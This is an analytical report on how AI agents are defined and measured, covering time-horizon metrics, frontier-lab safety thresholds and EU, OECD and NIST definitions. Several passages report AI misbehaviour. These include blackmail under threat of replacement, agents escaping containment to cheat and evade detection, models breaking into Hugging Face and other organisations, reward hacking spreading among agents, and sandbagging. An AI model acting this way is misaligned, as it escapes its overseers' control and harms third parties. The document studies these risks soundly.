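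In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield and colleagues (2025) compare research of this kind with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes sign language. When a chimpanzee called Washoe signed "water" and "bird" near a swan, some researchers thought she had made up a new word for the animal, but she might have been naming the water and the bird separately. Summerfield and colleagues argue that research on AI "scheming", the covert pursuit of goals that people didn't intend, has repeated several of the same mistakes. They say that researchers rely too much on striking anecdotes, often lack control conditions and a clear theory, and assume what they are trying to find out when they describe behaviour with words such as "wants" and "pretends".

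The complaint about controls applies only partly to the blackmail study. Anthropic varied whether the model faced replacement and whether its goal conflicted with the company's, and the models did not blackmail anyone when neither condition was present. The experiment therefore shows that the situation influenced the behaviour, but not that agency did, because Anthropic did not also test the same models as advisers to a person who controlled the account. An adviser that recommended blackmail would also be misaligned, though the person could refuse.

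The evidence no longer comes only from artificial scenarios. Bengio's September 2026 post *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* describes incidents in which agents escaped their containment to cheat on assigned tasks, tried to avoid detection and coordinated towards goals nobody had given them. These incidents make it much harder to dismiss the staged tests as role-play. But like the staged tests, they can't provide the missing comparison between agents and tools, because a system can't break into other computers without access to them.

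### Time horizons

Researchers can measure a system's ability to do long tasks without deciding whether it is an agent. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, uses the time that a skilled person would need. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), a model's time horizon is the length of task at which it succeeds half the time. The shortest tasks take a person a few seconds and need a single answer, while the longest are software projects that take hours. METR fits a curve to the results, which in simplified form is:

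P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^k)

Here t is how long the task takes a person, h is the time horizon and k sets how quickly success declines. With a horizon of four hours and k = 1, a model would succeed on 80% of one-hour tasks, 50% of four-hour tasks and 20% of 16-hour tasks. The curve has no sudden drop. A company that needed 80% reliability would put the same model's time horizon at one hour.

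Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of just under an hour in early 2025, or about 15 minutes at 80% reliability. Kwa and colleagues estimated that horizons had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. In February 2026 METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 14.5 hours, with a range from 6 to 98 hours. The range was wide because the model could already do nearly all of the available tasks. Newer models often finish software work that would take a skilled person a day or more, so the original tasks are now too short to measure the best systems well.

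The horizon refers to human working time, so a model might finish a four-hour task in ten minutes. It comes mostly from software tasks with clear instructions and automatic scoring, and it may be much shorter for work that depends on talking to colleagues. It also measures capability, so it doesn't show how likely a model is to misbehave.

### Cheating that spreads

An agent's behaviour can also depend on other agents, which a test of one system at a time will miss. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms* (November 2026), Sumer Vaid reports 17 preregistered experiments on reward hacking, or getting credit for a task by cheating on it. The experiments covered six frontier models and about 20,000 agents.

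Among agents that rarely cheated when they worked alone, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. Rejecting the teammate's cheat did little to prevent this, and agents that had started cheating kept cheating in new tasks. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

This is a very large jump, and the only difference was what the agents had seen. Their level of autonomy stayed the same. Vaid's results leave open whether a chatbot would also copy a bad example that a user pasted into the conversation. To find out whether a group of agents will cheat, an evaluator has to test the group, whatever its members are called.

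### One step or several

Comparing only chat and tool use can show that behavior differs, but it can't distinguish a sudden change from a gradual one. Rodríguez's stepwise design can, and it suggests that making the tools visible is an especially important step. For seven of the eight models, refusals fell more when the tools became visible than when the researchers then told the model to use them. The exception was Qwen3-32B, whose refusal rate fell 24 points when the tools became visible and another 44 when it was told to use them.

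For refusals of harmful requests, having tools is the closest thing to a boundary that anyone has found. It would put the search set-up on the agent side, as Anthropic's broad definition does. But the drop in refusals when models were given tools ranged from 9 percentage points for Gemma-4-12B to 57 for Llama-3.1-8B. The drop was also smaller when the researchers removed a leftover instruction to make tool calls, with average refusals of 77% instead of 69%. Because the boundary moves with the wording of the prompt, and perhaps with the format of a list, it reflects how developers currently train and deploy models, and better training could shift or remove it.

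The answer also depends on whether we look at one request or many. With tools, the models in Rodríguez's experiment went from almost never refusing to almost always refusing over a narrow range of apparent harmfulness. Each request can therefore switch suddenly from refused to accepted, but requests switch at different points, so the overall refusal rate changes more gradually.

None of these experiments isolates the effect of having a person approve each action rather than letting the system run unattended, although many definitions and scales of autonomy depend on that distinction. The paired studies also don't vary the number of steps while keeping the tools fixed. Most used models that only gave answers or made a few tool calls, so behavior that appears only after hours of work would not have shown up.

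A direct test would give one model the same requests in all four set-ups: chat, search, approval and unattended. A scripted user could approve or reject actions, and a set of harmless tasks would help show whether a model was being cautious or just inactive. With 400 requests and three attempts at each, this would take 4 × 400 × 3 = 4,800 runs per model. Cartagena and Teixeira paid about $120 in fees for their experiment of roughly 17,500 runs. Day-long runs would cost far more, but short ones would be enough to show whether models refuse less when nobody has to approve their actions.

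## Autonomy thresholds in company safety frameworks

AI companies have to decide which safeguards a model needs without an agreed definition of an agent. The largest developers use frontier safety frameworks, which are published policies that tie safeguards to dangerous capabilities. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all have thresholds related to autonomy, but none of them sorts its models into agents and tools.

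### From a description to a decision

A threshold begins with a description of something a model might be able to do. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on July 8 and was still the newest version in early December, has a threshold that covers automating AI research. It is met if either Anthropic's models could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a cost within a factor of five, or AI progress has accelerated dramatically for reasons that probably include automation.

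"Dramatically" means at least double the rate Anthropic would expect without much help from AI, and double the fastest rate it has seen over three or more generations of models. The company gives an example in which developers normally use three times as much computing power each year and make their algorithms three times as efficient:

Normal year: 3 × 3 = 9 times the effective scale
Year at double the rate: 9 × 9 = 81 times the effective scale

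The developer then chooses evidence, such as programming tests or the trend in benchmark scores, and applies safeguards if the evidence shows that the threshold has been met. At this threshold, Anthropic plans to log all its critical AI development work and have AI check the logs for threats, to assess its models' alignment systematically, and to fund ambitious security research. If the threshold has been met and the public version of Anthropic's risk report is heavily redacted, an outside reviewer must examine the full report.

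Companies also need someone to decide unclear cases. At Anthropic, an employee called the Responsible Scaling Officer interprets the policy and, with the chief executive, makes the final decision on each risk report. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, normally learn of the decision afterwards, but they must approve the report if its case for going ahead depends heavily on the risks other companies' models already pose.

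OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, last revised in April 2025 as far as public documents show, has two levels. A model that reaches "High" needs safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development. The Safety Advisory Group, a group of OpenAI leaders, recommends the safeguards.

### What the thresholds describe

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework also covers AI research, and since February 2025 it has included levels of "instrumental reasoning", which concern a model's ability to work around the people overseeing it. The table summarizes and compares the main thresholds.

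| | AI research | Autonomy and control |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (2026) | Models could replace all its researchers, or automation has doubled the rate of progress | People rely heavily on the system, it has wide access to sensitive assets, and it has a moderate capacity for autonomous action and subterfuge |
| OpenAI (2025) | High: as useful as giving every researcher a strong mid-career engineer. Critical: a superhuman AI researcher, or a new model generation in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 | Self-replication is a subject for research, with no threshold |
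| Google DeepMind (2025) | A model could replace any Google team that improves AI algorithms, or has made progress much faster than in the past | A model knows enough about its situation, and is stealthy enough, that it might undermine human control unless developers add safeguards |

OpenAI's Critical level refers to a superhuman "research-scientist agent", and Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025) reports that the company described AI systems as "increasingly agentic" in its 2025 revision. But the framework doesn't use the word "agent" to classify models, and a model that could do a superhuman researcher's job would be just as worrying if OpenAI called it a tool.

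Anthropic's threshold for misaligned systems comes closest to defining an agent, because it includes a capacity for "autonomous, goal-directed operation". But it reads more like one of Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's profiles with a minimum on each dimension. Two of its conditions, heavy reliance and wide access, describe how people use the system, so the same model could meet the threshold inside Anthropic, where it might influence how its successors are trained, but not in a chat window. Anthropic also has to cover in its risk reports any internal model that it uses for "large-scale, fully autonomous research". This deployment rule would separate the unattended set-up from the other three if the work were large-scale research.

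All these triggers depend on what a system can do or how people use it. Propensity becomes relevant later, when a developer argues that a model is safe. A developer whose model could sabotage its own safety tests might present evidence that it has no tendency to do so, and Anthropic lists such evidence as possible support for a safety case. This order makes sense for a policy about catastrophes, since developers can seldom be sure of a model's propensities. It also lets a company apply its framework without deciding whether the model has goals of its own.

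Thresholds based on capability are also vague. A regulator can calculate the computing power used in training, as EU law requires for one of its thresholds, but nobody has a way to calculate a "moderate" capacity for subterfuge. In 2025, Google DeepMind researchers tried to get closer to a measurement by publishing five tests of whether a model can get round oversight and 11 of how well it understands its own situation. Someone still has to decide how many passes would be too many.

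### How the wording changed

The early thresholds were mostly about a model surviving on its own. Anthropic's first policy, from September 2023, required stronger safeguards for models that could replicate and adapt autonomously. OpenAI's first framework, published that December, had a category called "model autonomy", and Google DeepMind's, from May 2024, included a threshold for a model that could acquire resources and use them to run copies of itself. All three companies have since given more prominence to models' ability to do AI research than to their ability to survive on their own.

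Anthropic records its changes, with reasons, in a log at the end of the policy and in notes on its website.

| Date | Change | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Autonomous replication now leads to further tests instead of automatic safeguards; a threshold for AI research joins it | Replication at the original level would not need the stronger safeguards, and faster AI research could outpace safety testing |
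| March 2025 | The research threshold becomes two, one for entry-level research work and one for dramatic acceleration | To clarify which capabilities need more than the current safeguards |
| February 2026 | A complete rewrite; acceleration now means fitting two years of 2018–2024 progress into one | Risk depends on every developer, so Anthropic separates its own plans from its advice to the industry |
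| April 2026 | Doubling refers to AI capabilities overall, not researchers' productivity | Readers could take the old wording either way |
| July 2026 | Steady or slowing progress does not count, however much AI contributes to it | The threshold is meant to catch the start of AI improving itself at a growing pace |

The July change is easiest to see with invented numbers. Suppose progress would have fallen to half its normal rate without AI tools, and the tools doubled it:

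0.5 × 2 = 1

Anthropic says the threshold is not met when AI has doubled the rate of progress compared with what would otherwise have happened but the overall rate is normal, because the same forces might keep cancelling out. The company admits that this threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

In 2025, OpenAI moved self-replication to a list of "research categories", along with sandbagging, which means hiding abilities during a test. According to The Decoder, OpenAI doesn't yet understand or measure these areas well enough, and a risk now has to meet five criteria before the company tracks it. One criterion is that the risk can be measured. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) presents the revision as a sharper focus on the risks that matter most. Mowshowitz objects in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that OpenAI downgraded or excluded important risks and left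 some changes out of its list. The measurability criterion does have the odd effect that a danger that is hard to measure gets no threshold, so the framework's requirements are weakest for the risks OpenAI understands least. Loss of control has since returned as one of four areas with risk tiers in a separate document, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*.

Shifting the thresholds from self-replication to AI research probably made them more relevant but harder to apply. An evaluator can test for self-replication by giving a model some money and a rented server and seeing whether it can copy itself. Measuring whether AI has doubled the pace of AI progress requires an estimate of how fast progress would have been without AI.

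### When the tests run out

A test can show that a model is below a threshold only if the model fails it. In February 2026, Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, the safety document published with the model, reported that the model had reached the top of most of the automated tests for AI research. The threshold then in force was the ability to do an entry-level researcher's job. To judge whether the model had crossed it, Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. Five at first answered that the model could already do the job, or could within three months with better scaffolding. When Anthropic contacted them, they explained that they had a different or easier standard in mind, or became more pessimistic on reflection. In the end, none of the 16 believed that better scaffolding could bring the model to the threshold within three months.

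Following up on surprising answers is good practice in a survey, but the company contacted only the people whose answers would have meant stronger safeguards. Self-reports are also poor evidence of what AI contributes. In a 2025 METR trial, experienced programmers believed that AI tools had made them about 20% faster, when the tools had made them 19% slower. The tools have improved a lot since then, but it isn't clear that people have become better at judging their own speed.

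Anthropic acknowledged that month that ruling out the threshold needed assessments "more subjective than we would like". It therefore published the sabotage report required for a model over the threshold, while maintaining that Opus 4.6 was under it. This is a sensible way to handle an uncertain case, since the safeguard no longer depends on whether the model is judged to be over the threshold. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the wider risk report Anthropic issued that February did not adequately support its claim that the risk was very low.

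Outside evaluators have faced the same shortage of tests. For Claude Mythos 5.1, released in September 2026, METR relied mainly on information from Anthropic: scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview with one staff member. It ran a few tests of its own over 10 working days. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) reported that capabilities relevant to AI R&D were also getting harder to measure, as had already happened with METR's time horizons.

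Anthropic's next risk report, in August, rated the risk from automated research as "low", although rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's reading of its 186 pages, finds noticeably less conviction now that the best task-based tests no longer distinguish between models. The threshold by then was a doubling of the rate of progress. According to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), the public report put the acceleration at "less than a factor of 2", while METR, which had seen the private version, calculated that its figures implied a factor of 1.97. The public statement was therefore true, but METR thought it understated the acceleration.

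METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models of July 15 posed little risk of catastrophe but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Most of the researchers involved at both organisations leaned towards thinking the models had not.

METR also made its own estimate, using a great deal of internal data. According to the summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), capabilities were advancing at about twice their rate from March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Ajeya Cotra of METR read the findings alongside Anthropic's policy and thought the threshold seemed to have been crossed already.

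The baseline matters as much as the new measurement. If the fastest earlier period with little AI contribution had been 20% faster than METR's comparison period, a factor of 2 would become 2 / 1.2 = 1.67, well short of a doubling. Anyone placing a company on either side of the line has to settle such questions first.

On November 9, Anthropic stated in its system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that the model had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The next day, the company told investors in a revised prospectus that it had determined the threshold was met. Zinner explains that the two statements are compatible because the policy lets Anthropic count expected as well as observed progress, and the determination rested on future models. Waiting for observations would have meant acting late, because the research behind faster progress is finished by the time benchmark scores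 show it. But a forecast is harder for outsiders to check, and the prospectus did not name the future models or give the expected acceleration.

OpenAI has had a similar dispute over hacking. In July 2026, after one of its models escaped onto the internet and attacked another company, experts asked in Fortune (2026) why the incident did not count as Critical. One suggested that the level might require a more serious vulnerability, such as one that gives an attacker control of a computer's operating system. On another occasion, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical hacking abilities. It had placed earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, at High. Its level for self-improvement has had less outside attention. *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* points out that self-improvement was the only tracked category in the GPT-5.5 system card with no outside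 evaluators.

### Measuring the share of work that AI leads

Anthropic has also begun to publish a number that changes gradually. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) covers how much AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee the company's agents, and how the company allocates its computing power. Using ratings from its own models, Anthropic estimates that Claude, under human supervision, led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February.

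*Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026) describes the concern that AI might go from collaborating with people to leading, and make decisions such as which direction research should take. The estimate shows that this change is gradual. A yes-or-no threshold would have been recorded as "not met" in both February and August, even though the share of work that Claude led grew at least 26-fold.

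The percentage still depends on a sharp line, because a model has to decide for each piece of work whether Claude led it or only helped. Epoch AI, a research group, has published a similar scheme that rates more than sixty AI research tasks from 0 to 5 for how far AI automates them. If 60 tasks counted equally and a rater put one of them on the wrong side of the line, the total would be off by 1/60, or about 1.7 percentage points. As with levels of agency, an error on one task matters less than an error on a single overall line would, unless the rater makes the same mistake on every task. That is a real possibility when a developer's models rate their own contribution.

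The percentage can't replace the threshold, because it measures something else. Suppose that it refers to working time, that the work Claude leads now takes no time at all, and that everything else goes at the old speed:

1 / (1 − 0.26) = 1.35

Research would then go 1.35 times as fast, well short of double. The real figure could be higher because Claude also speeds up work that people lead. It could also be lower because Claude's work takes some time and faster research does not always bring equally faster progress. A company could pass the threshold with a share of 20% or miss it with a share of 60%.

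The percentage gives warning because people can extrapolate from it, which they can't do from a series of "not met" verdicts. Mowshowitz quotes a projection by Benjamin Todd in which Claude leads most of Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and does nearly all of it by the end of that year. Such projections are rough. Anthropic suggests in its policy that it might be worth adding earlier, more easily measured thresholds with milder safeguards, and a share of research work would be one candidate.

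### Promises made in advance

The best argument for a bright line is that a company can commit to it before it has a finished model and a competitor is about to release a better one. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts that Anthropic, in the first version of its policy, promised to pause development if it could not put the next level of safeguards in place in time. A promise to respond "appropriately" would have made it much easier for the company to decide later not to pause.

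A precise rule also lets people see when a company breaks it. Anthropic's first policy required tests every three months, and in October 2024 Anthropic reported that it had finished one round three days late. It said the delay had allowed better testing, and it changed the interval to six months because the shorter one had led to rushed work. Both sides can use this example, because the rule was precise enough to expose a three-day delay but was still a poor rule.

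Anthropic has made a more general case against fixing details early. It gave up tests specified in advance because they might miss new dangers or signal danger too soon. It also dropped a requirement to test with a sixfold safety margin, saying that nobody could yet say with confidence what the right margin was. In 2025 it stopped promising to define each level's tests before reaching the level below, because capability thresholds "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels". Laudan made a similar point about the sciences. The original threshold for self-replication supports Anthropic's case, since the company had set it largely to have some threshold while it learned more about the threats.

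Anthropic withdrew its commitment to pause for reasons that had little to do with measurement. It argues that if one careful developer stops while others carry on, the least careful ones set the pace. It now promises to delay only in certain circumstances, such as when it has a clear lead or when its competitors have strong safeguards of their own. The argument may be right about competition, but the weaker promise makes a threshold less useful, however sharp the threshold is. Anthropic has now crossed its threshold for AI research and says it is still "evaluating the implications".

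Critics worry most that companies will change a threshold as their models approach it. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz expects that if a model crosses a threshold in a way that seems harmless, its developer will change the threshold or find a way round it. He would like companies to honour their thresholds even then. He also expects them to act if a model is obviously dangerous but technically below the threshold, so he thinks the wording has limited influence on what companies do in either case.

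Anthropic narrowed its threshold on July 8, one week before the date on which METR thinks the company may already have crossed it. The explanation is reasonable, since the threshold was written to catch runaway acceleration rather than steady progress, and the new wording did not stop Anthropic from declaring the threshold met four months later. But an outsider can't easily tell whether such a revision fixes a flawed threshold or avoids an unwelcome result. It would help if developers applied revisions only to later models and published the verdict under both the old and new wording.

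Outside evaluators could make that comparison if they had the evidence. The essay on OpenAI's red line proposes that independent bodies, rather than developers, should decide whether a model has crossed a threshold. METR's work at Anthropic is a partial step towards this. Anthropic could veto publication of a shorter review by Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) of the August report's section on misalignment, but it made no redactions. From the larger study, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR could state its conclusions freely, but readers cannot check much of the reasoning behind them.

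Progress had plausibly increased by a factor of between 1.3 and 3, so no wording of the threshold could have settled whether it had doubled. A developer can still decide in advance whether it must show that a threshold has been met or that it has not. OpenAI announced its uncertainty when it could not rule out Critical hacking abilities. Anthropic's threshold, by contrast, counts as met only once the company determines that it has been. If Anthropic instead had to show that the threshold had not been met, safeguards would start as soon as it could no longer do so with confidence, though that might be some months before they were needed.

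## How law and regulation define the boundary

A company can revise its own safety thresholds but not the definitions in a law. The EU's AI Act defines "AI system" but not "agent", and its rules for AI systems apply only to software that meets its definition.

### What counts as an AI system

The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) divide the definition into seven elements:

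1. The system runs on machines.
2. Its designers built it to operate with some autonomy.
3. It may adapt after deployment.
4. It has objectives, whether explicit or implicit.
5. It infers from its input how to generate outputs.
6. The outputs are things like predictions, content, recommendations or decisions.
7. They can influence a physical or virtual environment.

Adaptation is optional, because the Act says only that a system "may" adapt. The autonomy requirement excludes very little. On the Commission's reading, a system is independent enough if it produces an output that nobody specified exactly, even if a person typed in the input. A chatbot therefore meets the requirement as easily as a system that works unattended.

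Inference does most of the work of separating AI from other software. The guidelines exclude four kinds of simple software:

- **Basic data processing**, such as sorting a customer database or adding up a spreadsheet.
- **Aids to established optimisation methods**, such as machine learning that speeds up a physics simulation.
- **Classical heuristics**, such as a chess program that evaluates positions by fixed rules.
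- **Simple prediction**, such as forecasting tomorrow's temperature from last week's average.

By these standards, a payroll program is ordinary software, and a thermostat probably is too. AlphaGo is an AI system because it learned to play from data and experience.

Some of the exclusions are hard to reconcile with the rest of the guidelines. The Commission lists search and optimisation among the techniques that make something AI, and it includes early expert systems for medical diagnosis, but it excludes a chess program that works by searching. It also excludes linear regression while conceding that such models can infer. It treats many years of established use as one sign that a system does only basic data processing. Taken literally, this would allow a language model to fall outside the definition after enough years of use.

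The European Commission advises against applying the AI Act's definition of an AI system mechanically and says that no list or automatic test can settle every case. Its guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. Laudan would have considered this far too loose for a criterion. But the Commission also says that the vast majority of AI systems will not be subject to any duties under the Act. The duties come from narrower categories, such as prohibited practices and high-risk uses. A developer who wrongly assumes that a spreadsheet macro is an AI system will therefore usually lose little. Wrongly treating an AI system as ordinary software can matter more, because software outside the definition is also outside all the narrower categories.

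Under the guidelines, an AI system can produce either recommendations or decisions, a distinction similar to the one between tools and agents. If a recruitment system suggests a candidate and a person evaluates the suggestion, the output is a recommendation. If software applies the suggestion automatically, the output becomes a decision.

### Agents under the AI Act

The European Commission has no separate category for agents and calls the boundary between them and other AI "blurry". It does see broad agreement that an agent must at least take input from its environment and execute actions, for example by calling a function in another program. A typical agent contains a general-purpose model and has an interface, so the EU AI Act's rules for both models and systems apply to it. The Act bans agents that manipulate people harmfully or exploit their vulnerabilities. Since August 2026 it has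 also imposed transparency duties for agents that talk to people or generate content. Duties for high-risk systems follow in December 2027 and August 2028.

*AI Agents Under EU Law* describes the lack of a definition of agents as deliberate. Legislators wanted a definition based on what systems do, so that they would not have to update it whenever developers changed how they build them. Most agents share the same basic design, a language model that calls tools. Their duties depend on the field they work in, the actions they take and whose rights those actions affect. An agent that ranks job applicants is high-risk, while one that searches the web and writes summaries mainly has to follow transparency and copyright rules, even if it runs on the same model. A customer service agent that issues refunds becomes high-risk if a company builds it into decisions about credit or insurance.

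A developer therefore has to start by listing the system's actions, the data it uses, the other systems it connects to and the people it affects, and can decide later, or never, whether it is an agent. The list would also help an evaluator choose alignment tests, since it shows what the system can read and change.

Autonomy matters again for the underlying model because, along with tool use, it can determine whether the Commission designates the model as posing systemic risk. Both factors come from Annex XIII of the Act, which lists criteria without weighting them, much like the list judges use under *Daubert*. They are awkward to apply to models because the scaffold usually determines which tools a model can use and whether anyone approves its actions. The Commission would have to decide which scaffold to assume.

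### The compute threshold

Most models with systemic risk qualify by a much simpler route. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, which are single calculations such as an addition or a multiplication. For a typical language model, engineers estimate the total as six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. Take a model with 100 billion parameters:

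Trained on 16 trillion tokens: 6 × 10¹¹ × 1.6 × 10¹³ = 9.6 × 10²⁴
Trained on 17 trillion tokens: 6 × 10¹¹ × 1.7 × 10¹³ = 1.02 × 10²⁵

Only the second model crosses the threshold, although the two would probably be almost indistinguishable in use. The total also includes computing used for later training and for generating artificial training data.

The legislators chose computing power because they thought it reasonably approximated a model's capabilities. It is also practical because developers have to budget for computing before they begin, so they know roughly where a model will fall before anyone can test it. They must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will exceed the threshold.

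The threshold only creates a presumption of systemic risk. A developer can argue that its model is an exception because of its particular characteristics, and the Commission can accept or reject the argument. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold using the Annex XIII criteria, which include number of users, autonomy and access to tools. The threshold thus settles ordinary cases with little effort, and the graded criteria cover the exceptions.

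The number itself has not aged well. When legislators agreed on it, only a handful of models were above it, but Epoch AI had identified more than 30 by June 2025. Developers have meanwhile learned to get more from the same amount of computing. If efficiency triples every year, as in the example Anthropic uses in its policy, then after two years a developer could match a model at the threshold with a ninth of the computing:

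10²⁵ / 9 ≈ 1.1 × 10²⁴

That model would fall well below the threshold. The threshold also ignores the computing a model uses while it works, so reasoning for hours about a task adds nothing to a model's total. The Act lets the Commission change the number to keep up with such developments, but a new number would account for efficiency and still leave out computing during use.

The training compute threshold was not designed to identify agents and could not do so, since training compute is the same in the chat, search, approval and unattended set-ups. A legal line can therefore be precise and still miss what an evaluator cares about.

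### Definitions from other authorities

The OECD's *The agentic AI landscape and its conceptual foundations*, a working paper from February 2026, compares existing definitions and maps them to the OECD's definition of an AI system. All 18 sources in the comparison mention objectives and outputs, but only four mention data or input, according to PPC Land's *OECD maps what agentic AI actually is*. The OECD separates "AI agents" from "agentic AI". According to *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is*, an article on the OECD's own site, an agent senses its surroundings and acts on them with some independence, using tools when its goal requires them. Agentic AI generally consists of several coordinated agents that divide up complex work and operate for long periods with little supervision.

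The OECD paper also divides autonomy into four levels by how much control a person has over the system's actions. At the first level, the system only recommends actions. At the second, it acts if a person approves, and at the third, it acts unless a person stops it. At the fourth, it acts without any human involvement. The chat set-up belongs at the first level and the approval set-up at the second. The search set-up is harder to place because it searches without asking but leaves every other action to a person.

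Singapore's January 2026 governance framework for agentic AI says that "there is no consensus on what defines an agent" (quoted in Raji and Bashir, 2026, *Towards Agentic AI Governance*). Instead, it lists common features, chiefly planning and acting over several steps with some independence, and gives searching the web and creating files as examples.

*Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), from the US standards agency NIST, describes an agent system as at least one generative model plus scaffolding that gives it tools for a range of discretionary actions. The request covers only systems that can make persistent changes outside themselves, and excludes chatbots and document-search systems not set up to act autonomously. It lists human approval of consequential actions as one possible safeguard for agents, so a system that needs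 such approval can still be an agent.

France's competition authority uses "agent" much more loosely than NIST. The Autorité de la concurrence's *Opinion 26-A-05 of July 17, 2026* (2026) says agents can reason, plan and coordinate tasks with a degree of autonomy, and quotes a Commission description of them as "not directly controlled by a human". But its examples include writing emails and editing images. The authority also ran an experiment with two "agents" that recommend products, when agents that complete purchases were not yet available in France. This looser use is sensible for a competition authority, which wants to know who controls customers' access to shops. A chatbot that recommends one shop over another can affect competition without buying anything. The opinion's estimate that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic held over 84% of the world market in May 2026 would presumably change under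 NIST's narrower scope.

The table applies these descriptions to the two set-ups on which earlier definitions disagreed most.

| Source | Main features | Search | Approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| OECD, "AI agent" | Perceives and acts with some autonomy, using tools as needed | Probably | Probably |
| OECD, "agentic AI" | Several coordinated agents, working for long periods | No | No |
| Singapore | Some independent planning and action over several steps | Yes | Probably |
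| NIST | A model with tools that can make lasting changes outside itself | No | Yes |
| Autorité de la concurrence | Plans and coordinates tasks with some autonomy | Probably | Unclear |

Lawmakers can also deal with autonomy by referring to what a system does, without defining an agent, as California did twice in 2025. SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's figure. It requires large developers to address catastrophic risks, including a model carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight or evading its developer's control. AB 316 prevents anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing as a defense in court that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

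### Counting models or checking permissions

In *Mind the Gap: How the Technical Mechanisms of Agentic AI Outpace Global Legal Frameworks*, Osmond and Jego (2026) survey eleven descriptions of agentic AI and find technical mistakes in all of them. The eleven include the AI Act and guidance from several governments, but also an academic working paper and a press release from the Bank of Singapore. For Singapore's government, the survey uses a 2020 framework rather than the government's later one on agents.

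Osmond and Jego's clearest objection is to definitions that require several cooperating models. The European Data Protection Supervisor reserves "agentic AI" for a system that coordinates multiple agents, and a European Commission report on the agentic AI market defines it similarly. Osmond and Jego argue that a single model is highly agentic if it runs in a loop, can execute code and has permission to change a live database, while a dozen models that only pass messages to each other may be unable to affect anything. A rule based on the number of models would exempt the first system and cover the second.

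They are right about this, and the objection applies equally to the OECD's distinction if anyone uses it to assign duties. The number of agents still matters for testing because agents can learn to cheat from each other, as they did in Vaid's experiments. An evaluator should therefore find out how many agents work together, but only after deciding on other grounds that the system needs testing.

Osmond and Jego also reject levels of autonomy. In their view, an agent differs in kind from a chatbot because a developer has put the model in the sort of loop that a scaffold runs. This definition would give regulators the sharp line that others lack, and an auditor could look for the loop in the source code. But it draws the line in the same place as Willison's "tools in a loop", so the search, approval and unattended set-ups all get the same label despite their different permissions. Osmond and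 Jego themselves say that permissions largely determine how much harm a system can do.

Their proposed definition also has problems. It requires "minimal human intervention", which is a matter of degree, and it refers to perceiving and planning, although they criticise other definitions for attributing such human abilities to software. It also says that an agentic system operates within its instructions and guardrails. Under a strict reading, a system that broke out of its guardrails would no longer be agentic, although that is when a regulator would most want the definition to cover it.

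### The first enforcement cases

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic disclosed that a Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. The European Commission's AI Office, which had gained its enforcement powers on 2 August, sent both companies requests for information. Constantin (2026) reports in *'AI must remain under human direction'* that the Office had found the documents the companies volunteered insufficient. The requests covered, among other topics, whether the companies run models in environments the models cannot break out of. According to the Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, the companies also had to report every case in which a model breached containment, whether it affected the EU,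 and what they had changed since.

The legal dispute is about how the EU AI Act treats testing, and it doesn't depend on a definition of an agent. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a company puts a model on the market or into service. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), relaying a Euronews report, quotes the lawyer Barry Scannell as saying that it would be "a bit of a stretch" to treat an escape during development as putting an agent into service. An unnamed Commission official replied that the Act becomes enforceable once an escaped model affects the EU market. The Commission compares the situation to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

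Scannell's reading seems closer to the text. The exemption doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, but the Act uses that phrase for planned trials of a system's intended purpose, and an accidental break-in isn't such a trial. The Commission may have a better argument based on the duties of companies that already sell general-purpose models in the EU. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, cites a Bloomberg report that the incidents could count as failures of risk assessment during internal research. According to that report, formal proceedings could open in December or January, and fines can reach 3% of a company's yearly sales. In early December the Commission was still assessing the companies' replies.

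A definition of an agent would not have helped either side. The escaped systems used tools, worked over many steps and changed other people's computers without permission, so nearly every definition would have included them. The cases are difficult because of the models' stage of development.

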